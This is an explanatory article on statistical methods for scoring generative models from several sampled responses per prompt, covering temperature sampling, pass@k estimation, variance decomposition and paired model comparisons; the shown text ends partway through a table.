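# Judging a generative model by many sampled responses: how the number of responses changes measured quality, diversity and coverage

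## What is a set of k responses, and what can be computed from it?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content from a request, called a prompt. Most generative models make random choices while they produce a response, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. People who evaluate these models therefore often send one prompt several times, keep every complete response, and score the collection, called a response set. The number of responses in the set is k. Programmers use response sets to see whether any of several generated programs works, and creativity researchers use them to see how much a model's stories or suggestions vary.

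The score depends on what the evaluator computes from the set and on how many responses the set holds. For *NoveltyBench*, a test of how varied model responses are, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. Of the five responses they print, four name Maryam Mirzakhani and one names Terence Tao. All five are correct, so the average score is 100% and the set contains at least one correct response, but the count of different answers is only 2. Eight people at the researchers' institution answered the same question and named seven different winners, though eight answers leave more room for variety than five. A single response from any model would give a count of 1.

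### One response is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate the step with a toy customer-service assistant whose next token can only be one of four actions. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. The formula divides each score z by a number T, the temperature, before it converts the scores:

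probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Refuse | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it out. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. With p = 0.9, the first two actions in the column for temperature 1.0 add up to only 0.839, so the software also keeps the third and drops the refusal. The three remaining probabilities become 0.65,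 0.21 and 0.14, and the assistant cannot refuse at this step, however many responses are drawn.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model, a prompt and a group of settings together therefore assign a probability to every possible response. This is the sampling distribution, and one response is one draw from it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens. Nobody can write out a distribution that large, so evaluators learn about it by sampling responses. They usually care more about the answer than the wording, so *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all responses that give it.

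Any result about k responses holds for a model at particular settings, because the settings help define the distribution. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, measured coverage, the number of different useful results a language model produced, on five practical tasks, including molecule design and software repair. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, and the quality of single responses fell in 25 of those 38.

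Temperature has much less effect when one answer holds nearly all the probability. If two tokens have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 at temperature 1, doubling the temperature still leaves the first with 0.97. This may partly explain a finding in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which compared model responses with human survey data. Instruction-tuned models collapsed to a single output, and changing temperature and top-p did not fix this.

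As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy responses are repeatable under fixed conditions, but their score can differ from the average score over the model's distribution of responses. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Greedy decoding scored 24.8%, while 50 sampled responses per question at temperature 0.7 averaged 29.0%.

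Evaluators cannot choose the temperature or top-p for many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from any request in which the model reasons before it responds. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that set either one to a non-default value, and tells developers to omit both for Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fixes both settings for one of its Kimi models and returns only one response per request. An evaluator can still send the same prompt k times, but the responses will be samples from the distribution that the provider chose.

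Most of the mathematics of response sets assumes independent sampling, which means drawing each response from the same prompt and settings without showing the model its earlier responses. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, aim for this by opening a new connection with no previous context for every request. They concede that nobody can verify statistical independence for a closed model behind a commercial interface. Hydari and Iqbal note that the probabilities can shift from one request to the next because of the mix of requests the provider processes together, low-level numerical details and changes of model version. Asking for "a different answer" within one conversation makes each response depend on those before it, so formulas that assume independence do not apply.

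### The budget k and the pool size n

Evaluators use "number of samples" for two different numbers. The budget k is part of the question, as in "what is the chance that at least one of 5 responses is correct?" The pool size n is the number of responses the evaluator draws for each prompt to estimate the answer. For example, an evaluator can draw 100 responses and estimate the result for a budget of 5 by averaging over all groups of 5 among them.

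In molecule design, Le Bronnec and Yokota draw 50 responses to report results at a budget of 20 attempts, and in software repair they draw 20 for a budget of 10. The extra responses make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average over repeated evaluations) of the chance of at least one success requires a pool at least as large as the budget. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) describes a pool of two to four times k as sufficiently stable.

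Confusing the two numbers produces errors in both directions. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 responses to a hard question, finds one correct, and reports that the model can solve it. That result is for 100 attempts, and a user who asks once has roughly a 1% chance of getting a correct response.

An evaluator can also get n wrong by counting something other than responses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring software for coding agents that counted each unit test, a small automatic check on a program, as a separate attempt at the task. Suppose an agent makes one attempt and passes 4 of 10 tests. The attempt failed, so n should be 1, with no successes. If the software enters n = 10 with 4 successes, the standard formula gives a 0.976 chance of at least one success in five. An agent that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a perfect 1.000, because any group of five "attempts"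 must include a passing one. On simulated data for three agents, the mistaken calculation gave a mean of 0.966, while the correct one, with eight independent attempts per task, gave 0.042. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how many published scores contain it.

Notation varies between sources. Zhang, Cai and Chen use k for the pool size and n for the number of prompts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses N for the pool size and k for the number of runs selected from it. In the Moonshot interface, n is the number of responses returned by one request.

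### Three kinds of summary

Evaluators reduce a set of responses to a number in three main ways, and the number changes differently under each as responses are added. Suppose that each response to a prompt has a 30% chance of being correct, and that there are three different correct answers, which the model gives 20%, 8% and 2% of the time.

| Number of responses | Average success rate (standard error) | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of different correct answers |
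|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (0.46) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.30 (0.14) | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.30 (0.05) | over 0.999 | 2.87 |

The model is the same in every row, so the expected value of the average stays at 0.30, and additional responses only make the average steadier. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), so 100 times as many responses make the estimate ten times as precise. The average always describes a single response, which is why evaluators also call it one-draw quality or, for right-or-wrong tasks, pass@1. The number of responses in this column is only a pool size, not a budget.

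The chance that at least one response succeeds rises with k. If each response succeeds independently with probability 0.3, all k fail with probability 0.7ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.83 for five responses and 0.97 for ten. Pass@k is this probability averaged over prompts, so a model can have a high pass@10 even if most of its responses are wrong. When responses earn graded scores, the equivalent is max@k, the expected score of the best of k responses. It cannot fall as k grows, because another response can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged.

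The count of different answers also rises with k, but how fast depends on how the probability is divided among them. An answer with probability q appears at least once in k responses with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and adding these chances over the three answers gives the last column. At ten responses, the chance of at least one success is close to its maximum, while the rarest answer has only an 18% chance of having appeared. For the same model, an evaluator who draws ten responses will report about 1.6 different correct answers, and one who draws a hundred will report about 2.9. The count therefore depends on k as well as on the model, though people easily misread it as a fixed property of the model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that the number of different responses observed in their own version depends on the sample size. The same holds for diversity scores that build on the count.

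The choice of summary and budget can change which model looks best. On four of Le Bronnec and Yokota's five tasks, the configuration with the highest coverage after one attempt no longer led at the budget they chose for the main comparison.

### Which summary suits which purpose

A person who wants alternatives to compare, such as several repairs for the same software flaw, benefits from a later response only if it differs usefully from the earlier ones. For this purpose, a suitable measure is the number of different valid responses in the set, or answer coverage, the share of a prompt's valid answers that the set contains. Le Bronnec and Yokota point out that the usual ways of using several responses reduce the set to one result. Pass@k checks whether at least one response succeeds, best-of-N selection keeps one response, and self-consistency keeps one aggregate answer. Le Bronnec and Yokota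 consider this appropriate when only one final answer matters.

Pass@k and max@k are suitable when a user needs only one answer and there is a way to recognise a good one, such as running code against tests. Without such a check, a user who picks at random from the five responses in the example above has a 0.30 chance of success, rather than 0.83.

The average is the natural measure of reliability. Jiang and colleagues observe that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs that run to work. Yet the measure they propose, reliability@k, is still the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with the attempts counted correctly. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would have a reliability@5 of 0.83, which is a poor guide for an engineer who runs it once.

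Finding rare behaviour requires a large pool of responses. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred draws and a 63% chance in a thousand. The evaluator can estimate its frequency as the fraction of responses that show it, then calculate the chance that it appears at least once in as many responses as users will request. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing responses that show a given rare behaviour, and most of these methods spend most of their computation on generating and scoring responses. One practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) said she had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find unusual responses.

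In 2025, most benchmarks still scored models on a single or best response. In the *NoveltyBench* paper, Zhang and colleagues report that over 90% of 67 benchmark papers from the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling and the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations did so. This is a rough measure, since it comes from a footnote and covers only two venues, but a survey of well-known benchmarks by Zhang, Cai and Chen found a similar pattern. LiveBench and WildBench score the greedy response, while MT Bench and Alpaca Eval sample at random, and in either case the evaluator typically sees one response per prompt.

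## How reliable is a quality score from one or a few responses?

A model's average quality does not depend on the number of responses, but a measured average is an estimate that varies with the prompts chosen and the responses sampled. Variation from the choice of prompts is called data noise, and variation from resampling the responses is called prediction noise. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only prediction noise, so how much they help depends on how much of the error is prediction noise.

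Statisticians have long separated sources of variation this way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the method to language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and aims to estimate the model's average score over that population.

### Separating the two kinds of noise

Suppose a benchmark has M prompts and the evaluator draws n responses to each. Let pᵢ be the average score the model would get on prompt i over an endless run of responses, and let μ be the average of pᵢ over all possible prompts. The score of a single response is then

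score = μ + (pᵢ − μ) + chance error

The term pᵢ − μ measures how much easier or harder prompt i is than a typical prompt. It is the same for all n responses to that prompt, so averaging them leaves it unchanged. The chance error differs from response to response and is zero on average, so averaging n responses divides its variance by n. Let B be the between-prompt variance (the variance of pᵢ across prompts) and W the within-prompt variance (the variance of responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts). The mean score on one prompt varies by B + W/n, and averaging over M independent prompts divides this by M:

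variance of the benchmark score = B / M + W / (M × n)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With B = 0.10 and W = 0.15, it takes these values:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

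With 100 prompts, sampling more responses cannot bring the standard error below 3.2 points, because data noise remains. A 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations, extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The score in the first row is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

Zhang, Cai and Chen prove the formula for right-or-wrong tasks, where the variances W and B always add up to μ(1 − μ). This sum is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, as in the table. An evaluator with one response per prompt can therefore calculate the standard error from the accuracy alone, as √(μ(1 − μ)/M), without knowing how much of that error comes from prediction noise.

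The same sum shows why lowering the temperature does not make a score more trustworthy. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1, W falls to 0 and B rises to 1/4. Repeated runs now give the same score, so extra responses no longer help, but a different set of questions would change the score as much as before. When the model answers immediately with a single token, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes prediction noise without resampling, but it does not work when the model reasons before answering.

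W varies considerably between benchmarks. When Zhang, Cai and Chen drew 50 responses per question, Llama 3.1 8B had a standard error of 1.00 points on the 756 questions of MuSR. With one response per question and the same accuracy, the standard error would be 1.65 points, which implies that prediction noise makes up about two-thirds of the variance of a one-response score. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test.

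Zhang, Cai and Chen also report the gap between the best and worst single runs, and some of these gaps are too large to be sampling noise. If responses are independent, the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by about 4.5 standard deviations of prediction noise. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, that is about 2.3 points, which matches the reported gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, the expected gap is about 3 points but the reported gap is 18.6, so something probably went wrong in at least one run.

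All these calculations assume enough prompts for the average to follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such error bars are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The 100-prompt example is therefore useful for comparing designs, but an evaluator with so few prompts would need another way to calculate the interval.

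### More prompts or more responses?

For a fixed total of T responses, M equals T/n and the variance becomes (n × B + W)/T. This is smallest when n is 1, so one response to each of T prompts gives the most precise score. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related quantity, assuming new prompts are freely available.

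Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested ways of dividing a budget on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test from which MMLU-Pro derives. One design asked each question three times. Another used a small pilot study to decide where the next request would reduce the error most, so it added questions first. The design with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-guided design at every budget. When the available questions ran out, the pilot-guided design reworded the same questions, and its error kept falling. At larger budgets, it had half the error of a design that asked each question once in a single wording.

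New prompts usually cost money, since someone has to write each one and check its answer. If a prompt costs c times as much as a response, the most economical number of responses per prompt is √(c × W / B). With the variances in the table and a prompt that costs as much as 20 responses, that number is five or six. Evaluators can also sample more responses for hard problems than for easy ones, which matters most for estimates of pass@k.

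Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the specific prompts being tested, such as a published list of driving-test questions or a company's own recurring tasks. The variance then excludes data noise and equals W/(M × n). In the 100-prompt example, the standard error is 3.9 points with one response per prompt and 1.9 with four.

With a fixed list of prompts, however, a single response to each cannot show how precise the score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 runs. Suppose the evaluator observes one run per task and 40% succeed. If 40% of the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the full score is exactly 40%. If every task succeeds on some runs and fails on others, the full score could easily be 38% or 42%. One run per task cannot distinguish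 these cases, so a valid confidence interval has to allow for both.

Cheng and colleagues therefore use some of their runs to check how often repeated runs disagree. With 1,100 runs, they run all 880 tasks once and a random 220 a second time. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the unobserved runs probably match the observed ones, and the interval can be narrower. They compared this design with picking 1,100 runs at random, using recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Their intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. These intervals apply only to the 880 tasks, so a claim about general coding ability would need wider ones.

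### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, an evaluator can subtract their scores prompt by prompt. This is paired comparison. A hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so much of the data noise cancels. Let D be the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' values of pᵢ, and let W₁ and W₂ be their within-prompt variances. Then

variance of the difference = D / M + (W₁ + W₂) / (M × n)

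Suppose that both models have the variances used above (B = 0.10 and W = 0.15) and that their values of pᵢ have a correlation of 0.9. D is then 0.02. With a separate set of 100 prompts for each model and one response per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points. Using the same 100 prompts for both models lowers it to 5.7, and drawing ten responses per prompt from each model as well lowers it to 2.2. With separate prompts, ten responses per prompt would lower it only to 4.8.

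Pairing makes extra responses more valuable because it does not reduce prediction noise. The two models' responses vary independently, so their chance errors do not cancel, and in this example they account for 0.30 of the remaining variance of 0.32. If extra prompts were free, they would still help slightly more than extra responses, and 1,000 prompts with one response each would give a standard error of 1.8 points. If each new prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the most economical design uses about 12 responses per prompt from each model, compared with five or six when measuring a single model.

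Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's proposals, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Prediction noise weakens these correlations because they are calculated from observed scores. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between the underlying success rates would be only 0.36 between single right-or-wrong scores. Models can therefore agree much more closely about which questions are hard than the correlations between their observed scores suggest.

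Miller calculated the smallest true difference between two hypothetical models that a test with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. In this calculation, sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers that difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller made a small arithmetic error in the variance of the paired differences, but resampling still helps with the corrected figures, which are about 12.9 and 6.8.

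Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two kinds of noise on real models, which Miller had not done. Wang collected millions of question-level results and compared every pair of models evaluated on the same test, more than 100,000 pairs in all. Where the data included several responses per question, Wang split the noise in each paired difference into its two parts. For 500 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics, the data included about 1,000 responses from each model to each problem.

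The spread of per-question averages over n responses overstates the data noise because each average still contains some prediction noise, which an evaluator has to subtract. With five responses per question, Wang's estimates of the paired data variance were off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 questions. Prediction noise is also better estimated question by question than by running the whole benchmark a few times and comparing the overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

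Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. The last column gives the gap in measured score that would be significant at the 5% level for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 4 | 8 |
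| Paired, one response | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column is more lenient than Miller's standard. A model that is truly 11 points better would reach the threshold in the first row only about half the time, and detecting a difference 80% of the time would require a true gap of more than 15 points.

Across the benchmarks Wang studied, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On the MATH problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Wang compared two versions of one model from different points in its training. The data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 responses per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one response. Wang suggests that models trained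 on similar data with similar methods tend to do poorly on the same questions, which leaves little data noise once the scores are paired.

The split between prediction noise and data noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All of Wang's evidence comes from tests whose questions have correct answers, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of related questions.

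Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments but warns that a difference in averages may not matter in use. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%. If users can take a majority vote over many responses, both models reach about 100% accuracy. If a reliable checker can pick out correct responses, a model with a lower average can even do better. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With enough responses, an evaluator can show that a model with 61% accuracy on every question is better than one with 60%, but a user who asks once would hardly notice.

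### What one response shows about one prompt

Lucky and unlucky responses can offset each other in a benchmark score, which averages over many prompts, but not in a label for a single prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) examined how reliably one response shows whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen sent 876 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and collected 20 responses to each, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 32% of the requests, the 20 labels were not all the same.

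Larsen treated the most common of the 20 labels as the truth and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. A single response agreed 92.5% of the time, samples of three agreed 95.1% of the time and samples of ten agreed 97.8% of the time. These figures overstate agreement because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses that decide the majority. If the model splits evenly between two labels on a request, a new response would match the majority half the time, but one of the 20 would match it 59% of the time. Only 14.3% of requests had fewer than 16 matching labels, so the overlap probably inflates the 92.5% by no more than one or two percentage points.

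The figures for larger samples are less informative because the samples overlap with the 20 responses used to decide the majority. Ten responses are half of that set, and for an evenly split request this overlap alone raises agreement from 50% to roughly 75%. With all 20, agreement is necessarily 100%. A fair test would use a new set of 20 responses to decide the majority.

Mixing four temperatures in Larsen's design also has an effect in the other direction, since it adds differences that would not arise in an evaluation at one setting. At a fixed temperature, a single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are more inflated than the pooled one because each response is one of the five that determine the majority.

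Sampling more responses does not correct the labelling model's mistakes. A second labelling model disagreed with the first on 10.9% of the labels for the two generative models that both had judged, more than the 7.5% gap between one response and the majority. In a separate safety test, Messing found that the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while variation between repeated requests contributed less than 0.5%.

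For safety, the majority label may also be the wrong thing to estimate. In Larsen's data, one request for copyrighted material received 2 refusals, 11 partial responses and 7 full ones. The majority label, "partial", omits that the model complied fully about a third of the time. The frequency of each label is more useful here, but a handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of it.

Creative tasks have no correct answer, so quality is a matter of degree. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models listed unusual uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten wordings of the request 100 times each, giving 12,000 responses in total. Software rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response.

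| Source of variation | Share of variance in originality | Share of variance in number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the request | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Resampling the same model and wording | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remaining variance came from particular models responding better to particular wordings. The 10.6% for originality is low partly because each response's rating is already an average over about 48 ideas, which smooths out much of the chance variation. The shares also depend on what is compared. Twelve very different models and ten wordings create a lot of variance, which reduces the share due to resampling. In a comparison of two similar models with one wording, that share would be much larger. Haase and colleagues studied a single object, and all ten wordings request the same thing, so their results do not show how much scores would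 vary across different creative tasks.

### When prompts share a template

Dividing the variance by M assumes that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by reusing a problem template with different names and numbers. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34.

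Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how the number of templates affects the reliability of confidence intervals on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems generated from templates. Each evaluation used 100 problems and 16 responses to each from a small mathematics model. For each number of templates, Qiu drew 1,000 tests and checked how often a standard 95% confidence interval contained the score on the full pool of problems.

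| Templates × problems from each | Spread of scores between draws (points) | Intervals containing the full-pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The usual intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide across all four designs, although the true spread more than tripled. Every design used 1,600 responses, so more responses would not have solved the problem. If a model cannot handle the method that a template requires, it will tend to fail all ten versions of that template, and further responses only confirm the failure.

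A formula from survey statistics shows that drawing V problems from each template multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1) × ρ, compared with the same number of independent problems, where ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. At that value, ten problems per template multiply the variance by 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five problems per template to ten, with the same number of templates, reduces the standard error by only about 2%.

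An evaluator can use this factor to widen the interval, but needs a reliable value of ρ. Resampling whole templates from the ten in the test raised the share of intervals containing the full-pool score only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. When Qiu instead widened the intervals using a ρ estimated from problems outside the test, between 93% and 98% of them contained the score. The same correction worked less well for pass@16, where the share fell as low as 76%.

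Shared sources reduce reliability less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the spread of scores from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu used public results from ten earlier submissions to predict this increase for 119 others, and the prediction was within 3% of the typical value. Individual submissions varied more, so Qiu recommends that each team recalculate ρ from its own results after the evaluation.

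## How does the chance of at least one correct response grow with k?

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. It rises quickly with k on easy problems and slowly on hard ones, so the shape of a benchmark's pass@k curve depends on how the model's success rates vary from problem to problem.

If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on one attempt, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

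Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one response each, and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 responses was correct. They also show three problems that the largest Codex model solves with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If these three were the whole benchmark, pass@k would grow as follows.

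| Budget k | First problem | Second problem | Third problem | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.049 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.798 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The average success rate alone is not enough to calculate the last column. Putting the average, 0.358, into the formula for a single problem gives 0.99 at ten attempts, far above the true 0.63, because extra attempts add little on the easy problem and rarely succeed on the hard one.

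The best sampling settings also change with k, because varied responses help when only one has to be correct. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 was highest at 0.8.

### Estimating pass@k from a pool of responses

An evaluator does not know pᵢ, only that c of n sampled responses are correct. The simplest method is to draw exactly k responses and record whether any is correct. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1.

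Chen and colleagues draw a larger pool and use every group of k responses within it. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The n − c incorrect responses form C(n − c, k) groups in which every response fails, so the share of groups with at least one success is

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 2 of 10 responses are correct and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. If the responses include fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

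The estimate is unbiased because each group of k responses consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over all groups therefore has the right expected value, even though the groups overlap.

The simpler plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.67 for the same pool. It treats the five attempts as draws with replacement, so the same failed response can count more than once, and the chance of choosing five failures is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If each response can appear only once, that chance is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.22.

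For a single pool, the plug-in estimate may happen to be closer to the truth. If the model's true success rate is 0.2, pass@5 is 0.67, exactly the plug-in estimate here. Over repeated evaluations, however, the plug-in estimate is too low on average, because c varies from pool to pool and the function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave (it flattens as p rises). At k = 5, the function equals 0.41, 0.67 and 0.83 for p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so underestimating a true rate of 0.2 by 0.1 lowers the result by 0.26, while overestimating it by 0.1 raises the result by only 0.16. Averaged over all possible pools of ten, the plug-in estimate is 0.59, and the estimate from counting groups is 0.67.

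The shortfall is roughly k(k − 1)p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ / (2n), so doubling the pool of n responses about halves it. Chen and colleagues still found a shortfall when n was more than five times k. With the plug-in estimate, a model can therefore appear to improve simply because the evaluator drew more responses.

For a problem with a success rate of 0.2 and k = 5, sampling ten responses instead of five lowers the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate from 0.47 to 0.29.

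Some uses require every response to be correct. Evaluators often write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and for a single problem it equals pᵏ. The same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k) / C(n, k). The plug-in estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, is too high on average because pᵏ curves upwards. With 8 correct responses out of 10 and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the unbiased one is 0.22.

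The chance of at least one success in k attempts and the chance that all k succeed both depend on how success rates vary across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts per problem, the first model has a 0.996 chance of at least one success and a 0.004 chance of eight successes. For the second model, both chances remain 0.5 when averaged over problems.

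### Why the average failure rate falls slowly

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k, which they call coverage, over a much wider range, drawing up to 10,000 responses per problem. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% at one attempt to 7.1% at 10,000 on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia 160M, an even smaller research model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on problems from the MATH benchmark. However, no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

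These scores assume that someone can recognise a correct response. On the MATH problems, the pass@k of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% at 100 responses to 98.4% at 10,000. Methods that pick a final answer without knowing the solution, such as majority voting, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best over the same range.

Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves approximately follow

log(pass@k) ≈ a × kᵇ

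where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. When the model has solved most of the problems, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the share it has not solved. The formula then says that the failure rate falls as a power of k, so each tenfold increase in the budget divides it by the same factor. The fit was noticeably worse on MiniF2F-MATH, whose problems require proofs in a formal language.

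The average failure rate follows a power law because a benchmark mixes problems of different difficulty, even though the failure rate on any single problem, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.5, the average failure rate is 0.5ᵏ. If its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

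| Budget k | Failure rate if every success rate is 0.5 | Failure rate if success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0099 |

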